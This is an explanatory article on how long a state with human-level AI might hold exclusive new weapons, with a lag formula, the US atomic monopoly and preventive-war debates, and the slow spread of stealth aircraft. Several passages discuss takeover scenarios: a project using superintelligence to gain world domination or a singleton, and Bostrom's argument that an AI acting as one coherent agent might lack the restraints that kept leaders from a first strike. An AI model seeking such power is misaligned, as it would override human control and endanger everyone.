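# The time lag between human-level AI and new military technologies, and who would gain from it

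## What is the lag, and why does its length matter?

Suppose a state has human-level AI today, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, including research and engineering, at least as well as a skilled person. The state uses this AI to develop weapons. Its military advantage from a new class of weapon depends on when it has that weapon in service and when its nearest rival has an equivalent. If the state is years ahead, being first in AI brings a long military advantage. If the two dates nearly coincide, the advantage is brief, and if the rival's date comes first, the state gains no advantage from that weapon.

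Much of the writing on the subject starts from the question of whether the first project to build very capable AI could end up ruling the world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called that position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. A project can have this advantage without using it. The superiority required changes over time. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The same holds over shorter periods, since a weapon that takes fifteen years to reach service will face the defences that exist by then, even if it was designed against earlier ones.

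The holder of such an advantage might use it to build a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a dictatorship would qualify, but so would a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself. The idea bears on the lag because a temporary monopoly on a weapon could become permanent. Bostrom notes that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, above all in the technologies on which its security depends.

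*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on how an actor might gain such an advantage, proposes a definition that is easier to test. An actor must have both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The post gives the example of a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity, which a terrorist group might find acceptable but a democracy would not. Willingness does matter, but including it in the definition mixes a political judgement with a technical estimate. For questions of timing, it is clearer to keep Bostrom's definition and consider willingness separately.

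### Bostrom's argument about leads

In the fifth chapter of his book, Bostrom asks whether one project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. His answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next, and on how fast AI improves once it reaches human level, a phase he calls the takeoff. According to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), leaders in past strategic technologies were typically a few months to a few years ahead. With a lead of that size, a project whose takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks would almost certainly finish before the runner-up began its own. If takeoff lasted many years or decades, several projects would go through it at the same time, with none far ahead.

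The difficult case lies in between, and Bostrom works through an example. A project needs one year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, and it has a six-month lead over its rival. The leader might still dominate even though the two takeoffs overlap, because progress within the year may be uneven. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by the system's resistance to being improved. At some point, which he calls the crossover, the AI itself supplies most of the effort, and each gain then adds to the effort behind the next. Suppose the crossover comes after nine months and superintelligence three months later. The leader finishes in month twelve, but the rival, which started in month six, reaches its own crossover only in month fifteen. For three months, a superintelligent system faces one that has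 yet to begin its rapid improvement. Whether so short a lead could decide anything in practice remains in dispute; Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that it could.

The gap can also change. Ideas leak to followers, and governments may regulate the winner or seize its gains. But a leader who is far enough ahead may find it easier to stay there, and an AI project may have less trouble with disloyal members than a human organisation does. According to Grace, Bostrom allows for all of these, which is one reason his argument yields a range of possibilities rather than a firm prediction.

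Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contributed a contrary view to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. A small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it normally does better by selling or leasing its technology, because a technology is more useful the more widely its owner can deploy it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

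That figure is a strong objection to the idea that a laboratory could conquer the world on its own, but a weaker one to the idea that a state could. By the same proportion, a government able to spend a trillion dollars on its programme would need only a tenfold rise, and it would already have armed forces and factories. Christiano's point about diffusion still applies at that scale, and so does Grace's caution that all the copies of an AI together could be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties would control different copies. To gain an advantage, one party would have to be able to direct the capability to a single end and keep others from having it.

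### Three intervals under one name

Bostrom's argument is about leads in AI. Turning a lead in AI into a lead in weapons takes a good deal of other work, and "the lag" tends to refer to several intervals at once.

One is the AI lead, g (for gap), which is the time between the first actor reaching a given level of AI and its nearest rival doing so.

Another is the conversion lag, the time from having human-level AI to having a new weapon in service. It consists of design time, which covers research, experiments and engineering up to a working prototype, and fielding time, which covers testing, production, training and organisation until useful numbers are in service. The leader and the rival have their own conversion lags, Dl and Dr, which may differ. Both also depend heavily on the weapon. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium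 and a biological one needs a laboratory, whereas a cyberweapon needs only a computer. The same post lists the standard reasons to expect a long conversion lag: a "wonderweapon" may require electrical power, physical experiments and other slow or costly inputs as well as intelligence, existing forces may have trouble absorbing it, and it may not work as intended outside the test range.

The remaining interval is copying time, c, which runs from when the leader first fields the weapon to when the rival fields an equivalent by imitation or theft. Stealing the plans while the leader is still designing the weapon shortens the rival's own programme, so it belongs under Dr.

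These intervals can be combined in a simple formula, which is this reference's own bookkeeping and not a result from the literature. Start the clock on the day the leader has human-level AI. The leader fields the weapon at time Dl. The rival can develop the weapon with its own AI, in which case it fields at g + Dr, or it can wait until the leader's weapon appears and copy it, in which case it fields at Dl + c. Whichever route is quicker ends the leader's monopoly. The exclusive period W, during which only the leader has the weapon in service, is therefore

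W = min(g + Dr, Dl + c) − Dl

or, after taking Dl inside the brackets,

W = min(g + Dr − Dl, c).

A positive W gives the leader a usable advantage only if it exceeds the time needed to build enough of the weapon for the leader's purpose and then use it, in war or as a threat. In the discussion under Grace's post, two readers disagreed about whether the United States could have built enough early atomic bombs to dominate the world. One suggested that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. The other replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle the disagreement now, but it is more about numbers and production rates than about who had the bomb first.

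A state must also be willing to use its advantage, a condition the formula leaves out. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, and both sides knew this would not last. Several hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war. The idea never got further than a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll.

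### Four cases in years

The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the intervals interact.

| Case | g | Dl | Dr | c | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides convert equally slowly | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 0.5 |
| The rival converts more slowly | 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 15.5 |
| The rival converts faster | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 15 | −1.5 |
| Software with no conversion lag | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 or more | 0.33 |

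If one side has a six-month lead in AI and both sides need ten years to turn their AI into a weapon, the leader fields the weapon in year 10 and the rival in year 10.5. The gap would still be six months if both sides needed two years, or thirty. Copying doesn't shorten it, because the rival's own programme delivers the weapon long before an imitation could be ready.

A rival that needs 25 years for conversion, perhaps because it lacks the industry or the test facilities, would deliver its own weapon in year 25.5 and a copy of the leader's in year 30, so the leader would have the weapon to itself for fifteen and a half years. Only half a year of that comes from the lead in AI. The other fifteen years come from the rival's slower conversion, and it would still be that late if it had equally good AI on the same day as the leader. Copying matters more in this case because it limits how long W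 can be. If the rival could imitate the weapon within five years of seeing it, W would fall to five, even if its own programme was going badly.

The negative figure means that the leader in AI fields the weapon after its rival. The rival reaches human-level AI six months later but needs only six years to field the weapon, while the leader needs eight. The rival has the weapon in year 6.5 and the leader in year 8, so only the rival has it for a year and a half. This could happen if the rival has more spare factories, accepts more risk in testing, or had begun developing a similar weapon before human-level AI arrived. In general, the rival fields the weapon first whenever the leader's conversion lag exceeds the rival's by more than g.

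If we assume that pure software has no conversion lag, the formula reduces to the AI lead, here four months, provided that copying is no faster. Copying may well be faster. A rival that could capture the program and reuse it within a month of its first appearance would cut the exclusive period to a month. Assuming zero lag simplifies reality, but much less for a program than for an aircraft.

### What a long conversion lag does

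A long conversion lag does not by itself lengthen or shorten the exclusive period, because a delay that is equal for both sides leaves the gap between them unchanged. The length of the exclusive period depends on differences between the two sides in when they get the AI, how well they turn it into hardware, and how easily one can imitate the other. Two common conclusions therefore do not follow. One is that a lead of a few months in AI cannot matter if new weapons take decades to build. The other is that the leader will keep such weapons to itself for a long time, because weapons that take decades to build also take decades to copy.

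A long lag, however, gives rivals time to react, and their reactions change the quantities that the formula treats as fixed. A state that learns in year 2 of a weapon due in year 10 has eight years to start its own programme, steal designs, prepare defences or try to stop the leader. With a lag of three months, it may have no time for any of these. Long lags therefore tend to favour the follower in practice, even though the formula is neutral, but a rival without the industry to act on the warning gains little from it.

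How early a rival gets that warning depends partly on how unfamiliar the weapon is. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts that the first dangerous technologies from advanced AI will be ones people already foresee and would otherwise expect within 20 to 50 years, since these are easier to reach than anything wholly unknown. It cites H. G. Wells, who described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. If so, the leader's competitors will often know what to look for, and some will already have their own programmes, which brings Dr closer to Dl. If the weapon instead relied on principles nobody had thought of, the rival would have to start from nothing.

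The AI lead may also change over time. RAND has studied when an early lead in AI becomes lasting dominance and when it remains temporary, under the name "decisive economic advantage". It describes a feedback loop in which AI capability, deployment in the real economy and reinvestment widen the gap between leaders and followers. A leader in that position could spend its growing income on test sites and factories, which would lower Dl but not Dr. An advantage that began in AI alone would then lead to an advantage in conversion.

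The steep progress that worries Bostrom could make an exclusive period decisive instead of negligible without making it any longer. If the rival's AI follows exactly the same path as the leader's, six months behind, then its weapons programme also runs six months behind, and W stays at six months however steep the path. If progress is slow, the leader has a somewhat better weapon for those six months. If progress is very fast, the leader might have a weapon against which the rival has no defence at all, and might need only weeks to build it in quantity.

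### When the clock might start

The formula does not include the date on which human-level AI arrives, which is useful because forecasts of that date differ by decades as of late 2026. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, as quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May, gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October and found that 22.3 per cent thought artificial general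 intelligence already exists and 3.9 per cent thought nobody can build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

Some of this spread comes from definitions. The Cybernews survey asked about a system at the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, while Lifland's group, in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), meant AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The recent record counts somewhat against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts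 that reach to 2050. The arrival date matters for the conversion lag because human-level AI in 2027 would have to work with roughly the factories, test ranges and procurement offices that exist now, whereas arrival in 2050 would give both leader and rival more than twenty years to change them.

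## How long did past leaders keep strategic weapons to themselves?

Bostrom claims that leaders are typically a few months to a few years ahead, and he supports this by comparing twentieth-century technology races. The table below rebuilds that comparison for five of those races. The first four rows give the dates of the first successful test or launch. The last row, for missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target (MIRVs), gives the years they entered service. The fission dates and the first two fusion dates match those in historian David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*; the others are the commonly published ones. Both lags are measured from the leader's date.

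| Technology | Leader | Runner-up | Third country | Runner-up's lag (years) | Third country's lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | UK, October 1952 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | UK, November 1957 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Satellite launch | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | France, November 1965 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
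| Intercontinental missile | USSR, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | China, May 1980 | 1.3 | 22.7 |
| Multiple-warhead missile | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | France, 1985 | 5 | 15 |

Bostrom's summary is reasonably accurate for the second country to acquire each weapon. The lags run from four months to five years, with a median of about three years, although those for the fission bomb and the multiple-warhead missile are long for "a few" years. The summary is wrong for the third country, where the shortest lag is five years and the longest nearly 23. In these races, a second country soon matched the leader, and years then passed before a third did.

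The lag in the fusion row depends on which Soviet test counts as equivalent to the first American one. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the American test, but did not test a two-stage weapon until November 1955. Using the earlier date cuts the lag from three years to less than one and lowers the median for the whole table to 1.3 years.

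Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, added France (1960) and China (1964) to the fission row, which puts the fifth nuclear power 19 years behind the first. He also pointed out that the two quickest followers had help from the leader, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb programme and Britain had been a formal partner in it.

### What the dates leave out

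A first test shows that a design works, but it does not put a weapon in service. The fusion device that the United States tested in 1952 was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile, the R-7, and in November 1957 the Gaither Report, an official American study, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. But the R-7 was so cumbersome that the Soviet Union never kept more than a handful ready to fire, and by 1962 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union.

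The selection of cases is a bigger problem. All five rows concern weapons and rockets that both superpowers badly wanted and pursued at great expense, and a list of technologies that rivals raced for will show short lags. It leaves out cases in which the rival lacked the means or interest to follow quickly, such as stealth aircraft. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people remember the nuclear race because a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that most technologies are unlike that. The rows are also not independent, since the rocket that carried the first satellite was a version of the R-7.

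Stopping at the third country also leaves out the countries that took much longer. Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, six decades after the United States. Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed in 1981, never built one, and South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. For a latecomer, the lag depends as much on what other states will permit as on how hard the physics is.

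The value of an exclusive period depends partly on where and how the leader deploys the weapon, so it can't be measured from dates alone. Chyba (2020) illustrates this with multiple-warhead missiles. In silos that an enemy can hit, they give that enemy a reason to strike first, because one or two of its warheads might destroy many. The same missiles threaten stability less when they are on submarines that nobody can find.

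### How the United States came to be first

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Toby Ord (2022) treats the fission bomb as almost a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it. Germany had an early lead in ideas. Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission there in December 1938, and the German war office had a secret project by the following spring. Britain then moved ahead on theory. Its scientists had to explain to the Americans that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the uranium would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. The head of the American committee filed the British report without showing it to his scientists.

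The United States overtook everyone by spending heavily. According to Ord, it spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, and the Manhattan Project employed about one American in a thousand at its peak. About 60 per cent of the budget went on separating uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, from the chemically identical and far more common uranium-238. Nobody knew which separation method would work best, so the project tried them all in parallel. It also developed a plutonium bomb alongside the uranium one and finished the first of each within three days of each other.

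Designing and fielding the atomic bomb took less than seven years from the discovery of fission, and roughly half that from when the US government fully committed to it. Most of the effort was industrial. Building the plant accounted for 89 per cent of the money spent on gaseous diffusion, the main method of separating uranium isotopes. Britain was ahead in the theory, but that was of little use without such plants, and Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort.

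### What the Soviet Union gained from spying

The Soviet atomic bomb project was small for most of the war. Moscow cut its priority after the German invasion in 1941, and in 1943 the project had about twenty scientists and thirty support staff. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that turned it into a crash programme. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949. According to Holloway, this was twenty months behind the government's target but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

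Soviet agents had thoroughly penetrated the Manhattan Project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who came to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with the British team, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and Theodore Hall and David Greenglass supplied more information from Los Alamos. The first Soviet device was closely modeled on the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. By most estimates, espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. If so, the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted until 1950 or 1951.

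Even with a stolen design, and with proof from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, the Soviet crash programme took four years, at least as long as the Americans had needed once they fully committed. The country had just lost much of its industry, and it still had to build reactors and obtain ore. The United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. Ord reports that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, said uranium captured in Germany brought forward the programme's first plutonium reactor by about a year. On these figures, the German uranium saved Stalin nearly as much time as his spies did. The attempt to corner the ore could only have delayed him, because low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control.

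### What the United States had during its monopoly

Only the United States could explode an atomic bomb for just over four years, from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949. Declassified government counts, for the end of 1945 and the middle of each later year, show how few bombs it had.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Delivery and production |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | One bomber group with specially modified B-29s |
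| 1946 | 9 | The same group |
| 1947 | 13 | The same group, still with only a few dozen suitable aircraft |
| 1948 | 50 | About 30 modified B-29s; newer B-50 and B-36 bombers begin to arrive |
| 1949 | 170 | Mass production of bombs starts in March; more B-50s and B-36s |
| 1950 | 299 | About 250 aircraft able to carry the bomb |

Even fewer bombs were ready for use. According to one account, the stockpile in April 1947 consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. A team of about forty men needed roughly two days to assemble one. Most had a yield of around 20 kilotons, and the bombers that would have carried them were slower than the jet fighters then entering service.

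In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and preferably 466. The United States reached the lower figure only in the last year of its monopoly. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the first bomb built in quantity went into production in March 1949, a little over five months before the Soviet test. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) estimates that the United States had produced roughly 66,500 nuclear weapons by the middle of 2013. About a quarter of one per cent of those existed when the monopoly ended.

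Very few people knew how many nuclear weapons the United States had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) records that Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a handful of officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Secrecy made bluffing possible. Truman sent B-29s to Europe as a nuclear warning during the Berlin crisis of July 1948, but the aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

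American war planners were correspondingly cautious about what the bomb could do. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces their plans from Pincher in 1946 to Crankshaft in 1948. All relied on a rapid atomic air offensive against Soviet industry, much as the Allies had bombed Germany, and Pincher also provided for an invasion in case the bombing failed. In the Harmon Report of 1949, a committee of officers estimated that an attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without appreciably weakening the will to fight, and might even unify the population behind the government.

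Holloway describes Offtackle, the plan that followed in December 1949. It assumed that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe despite the bombing, and that the Allies would have to hold Britain and North Africa and fight their way back onto the continent, as they had in 1944. The fragmentary evidence on Soviet planning in 1950 suggests that Moscow expected much the same war. Neither side's planners thought the bomb alone would win it.

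### The case for striking first

Several prominent people nevertheless wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out. The mathematician John von Neumann believed even during World War II that Soviet spies had obtained many details of the bomb. He expected that a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would inevitably lead to war and, according to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, recommended a nuclear strike on Moscow to avoid a worse war later. According to Perkins (1994), the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for war only if the Soviets refused certain terms. Russell hoped the threat would be enough to make Moscow accept world government or international control of atomic energy.

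Preventive war had more support inside the armed forces than public statements suggested. Gentile quotes Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had no objection to atomic attacks on Moscow and other cities and strongly favoured a preventive war. Ofstie also served on the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In its final report, in December 1947, the board argued that offensive measures were the only generally effective defence against a surprise atomic attack, and that the United States should redefine aggression so that it could act before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this and sent him the report, with the relevant paragraphs in brackets and a note that the decision was political.

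The loudest calls for preventive war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. The Soviet test had made the advocates' argument more urgent, because the Soviet stockpile would now grow with each year of delay.

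Truman refused to start a preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs that you don't "prevent" anything by war except peace. Attacking first would also have gone against a widespread belief that the United States did not start wars, and against the official policy of containing the Soviet Union rather than rolling it back. Gentile warns against reading too much restraint into the period. In his view, Truman later described the late 1940s in terms of deterrence, whereas planners at the time were trying to work out how to win. Eisenhower recoiled from the likely death toll of a preventive war, but in early 1953 he was still prepared to consider using battlefield atomic weapons in Korea.

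The United States could also have exploited its monopoly peacefully. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control between July 1944 and June 1946. The best known is the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have handed its nuclear capacity to an international agency and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on Bostrom's chapter, presents this as the gentler of two routes to a single world authority. The other was a nuclear first strike or the threat of one. Stalin saw that the American side could outvote him, and the plan failed.

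### Could four years have been enough?

A more ruthless government might have got much more out of the monopoly. Until August 1949 the Soviet Union had no means of nuclear retaliation. An attacker that cared nothing for casualties or allies might have wrecked the Soviet nuclear programme, and bombed it again whenever it revived, without occupying the country. The United States was also short of bombs partly by choice, because it demobilised after 1945 and at first built up its arsenal slowly. Had it kept up its wartime effort, it would presumably have had dozens of bombs well before 1948. Shulman accepts that the United States could have tried to maintain its monopoly, but says this would have taken a great many resources and lives.

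Evidence from the time suggests that the United States could not have used its nuclear monopoly to defeat the Soviet Union, at least before 1949. With nine or thirteen bombs and a few dozen aircraft, it could have done terrible damage to several cities, but the Soviet army would still have been in the middle of Europe. Even the larger attack considered in the Harmon Report would have left more than half of Soviet industry standing. Stopping the Soviet bomb was a more limited goal, but it required knowing where the plants were, and an intelligence service that misjudged the date of the first test by years is unlikely to have known this well. A commenter on Grace's post added that even if the United States had come to dominate the world this way, it would have found it very hard to keep that position.

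Part of the disagreement is about leaders' willingness to take risks. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom thinks that human leaders hold back because they will not stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, because their coalitions can split, and because a first strike would have been enormously expensive and deeply immoral. He argues that these constraints might not apply to an AI that was a single coherent agent. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) gives the constraints more weight, arguing that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed dominance to be achievable or safe. That is evidence of what presidents believed, but it does not settle what a leader with other beliefs could have done. Bostrom's argument is also limited here, because a greater appetite for risk would not have produced more bombs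 in 1946.

The United States was better placed to win a nuclear war after it lost its monopoly than while it had one. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only three bombs, including the one it had tested. In April 1950 an American policy paper, NSC 68, estimated that the Soviets would need another four or five years before they could launch a surprise nuclear attack on the United States. By 1953 the American stockpile had passed a thousand weapons. If a ruthless leader could ever have destroyed the Soviet Union as a military power with little risk of nuclear retaliation against the United States, it was probably between 1950 and 1954, though Western Europe would have been exposed to it.

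Counting from first tests gives the wrong dates for the American nuclear advantage. The monopoly ended in 1949, when the United States had only just begun to build bombs in quantity, but its advantage in usable weapons lasted several more years and grew for much of that time. Washington could not have planned confidently around the end of either the monopoly or the advantage, because it had expected the Soviet bomb to come later.

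The monopoly also helped less in negotiations than American leaders had hoped. At the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, the Americans expected the Soviets to be more pliable. Holloway shows that Stalin instead took a harder line because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. The bomb did make him cautious about starting a war, and it gave the United States the confidence to commit itself to defending Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. These gains fell far short of the power to dictate terms to Moscow.

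## Why did stealth take decades to spread?

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but the first foreign stealth aircraft entered service 34 years after the first American one. It took that long even though a Soviet physicist had published an essential part of the theory in 1962 and China had obtained a crashed American stealth aircraft. Stealth is the strongest modern case for expecting a leader to keep a new weapon to itself for a long time. Whether weapons designed with human-level AI would spread as slowly depends on what caused the delay.

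### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar transmits radio waves and measures the echo from whatever they hit. An object's radar cross-section, σ, expresses the strength of that echo as an area. It depends on shape as well as size. A flat metal plate facing the radar returns a strong echo, but if the plate is tilted a few degrees, it reflects most of the energy away from the radar.

Reducing the cross-section shortens the range of detection by less than one might expect. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft, so their intensity falls with the square of the distance R. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return, which adds another factor of R². The power that reaches the receiver is therefore proportional to σ/R⁴. If the radar needs a certain minimum power to register an aircraft, its greatest detection range is

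R_max ∝ σ^(1/4)

Halving the range at which radar can detect an aircraft takes a 16-fold cut in its radar cross-section, and reducing the range to a tenth takes a 10,000-fold cut. The historian Peter Westwick (2021) reports in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that the American programme aimed for the tenfold reduction in range. An aircraft shrunk to a ten-thousandth of its size would be about as big as a gnat, so the designers had to keep it roughly as large as before and suppress its radar echo.

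The effort was worthwhile because so much of air defence depends on range. If a radar can detect an ordinary bomber at 200 miles, and the bomber flies straight at it at 600 miles an hour, the defenders have twenty minutes' warning. If the radar can detect a stealth bomber only at 20 miles, they have two minutes at the same speed. The radar also covers only a hundredth of the area against the stealth bomber, so stations whose coverage used to overlap now have wide gaps between them.

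Designers reduce the cross-section mainly by angling or curving the aircraft's surfaces so that they reflect radar waves away from the transmitter. They also use materials that absorb some of the waves. Engineers had worked on such materials since the Second World War, and Lockheed used them on its SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft, but Westwick considers shape more important.

Shapes that work well against radar tend to fly badly. Kelly Johnson, the founder of Lockheed's Skunk Works design division, thought that the faceted aircraft his successors were planning would never fly. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) notes that he would have been right without fly-by-wire, in which a computer constantly adjusts the controls faster than a pilot could. Stealth also needed computers at the design stage. Physicists modelled an aircraft as a collection of simple shapes and calculated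 how each would scatter radar waves, which was far too laborious to do by hand.

### From a Soviet theory to a Chinese fighter

Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, found a way to fill gaps in the theory of radar scattering and published it in the open Soviet literature. A US Air Force programme for translating Soviet technical papers brought his work to American designers, and those at Northrop in particular saw it as a breakthrough. They were well placed to use it because the Air Force had paid for research on radar scattering since the 1950s and had a range in New Mexico that could measure very faint echoes from model aircraft.

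The United States also had more reason to want stealth. Soviet-made defences had shot down many American-made aircraft over Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. In 1974 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, combined the separate lines of research in one programme. Lockheed won the first contest with a small prototype called Have Blue and then built the F-117, an attack aircraft. Northrop won the contract for the B-2 bomber in 1981.

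The main dates are below. Those for Have Blue, the B-2 and the Su-57 are the commonly published ones.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1962 | Ufimtsev publishes his theory |
| 1974 | DARPA and the US Air Force start the stealth programme |
| 1977 | Have Blue makes its first flight |
| 1983 | The F-117 enters service in secret |
| 1988 | The Pentagon discloses the F-117 |
| 1989 | The B-2 makes its first flight |
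| 1991 | F-117s attack Baghdad on the first night of the Gulf War |
| 1993 | The Air Force receives its first operational B-2 |
| 1999 | Serbian forces shoot down an F-117 |
| 2005 | The F-22, an American stealth fighter, enters service |
| 2017 | China's J-20 enters service |
| 2020 | The Russian air force receives its first production Su-57 |

Sources disagree about when the F-117 entered service. The Gillis' *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) gives 1987. Westwick places its deployment five years before its disclosure in November 1988, and RealClearWorld's *The New B-21 Raider Is a System of Systems* (2023) also gives 1983. Counting from 1983, China took 34 years to field its own stealth aircraft, the J-20, in 2017, and Russia took 37 years. Counting from 1987, China took 30 years.

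The gap is much shorter between similar aircraft. The J-20, a fighter, followed the F-22 by twelve years. But when the Gillis wrote in 2019, three decades after the B-2 bomber first flew, nobody had matched it.

The 34 years also include a long period when China was not trying to build a stealth fighter. It began work on one in the late 1990s, about fifteen years after the F-117 entered service, and then took roughly twenty years to field it. The Soviet Union might have been quicker. According to Westwick, it learned of the American programme by 1975, largely from the trade press, and a Soviet physicist had supplied part of the theory. But the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Russia had little money for new aircraft in the following decade. Some of the American monopoly was therefore due to the collapse of its nearest rival rather than to the technology itself.

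### Why publication and theft did not close the gap

China had a lot of help. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and, according to the Gillis, obtained about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies and had the F-117 wreck from Serbia to study. Russia and Israel had also helped with its earlier fighters.

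Although China had stolen a great deal of technology, the J-20 still took about as long to develop as the F-22, which entered service roughly twenty years after its programme began. The J-20 was not dramatically cheaper either. The Gillis cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, but those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent.

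The Gillis attribute the slow spread of stealth to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s, and about 300,000 by the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million, and the F-35 on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

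Imitating a complex weapon requires what the Gillis call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test sites, machine tools and experienced staff that a country needs to use foreign knowledge. For example, the Walker spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its submarine propellers so quiet, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to reproduce them. Johnson similarly claimed that the Soviets could not have copied the SR-71 even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld the titanium.

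Blueprints also leave out much of what the builders know. Three screws protruding by less than an eighth of an inch can ruin a stealth aircraft's low radar cross-section. The radar-absorbent materials changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity, and Lockheed's workers had to learn how each one behaved. Lockheed and Northrop kept designers and production staff in the same building so that the people assembling an aircraft could tell the designers what would not work. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people acquire it through practice and cannot fully write it down. The former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors argue that this makes it very hard to steal.

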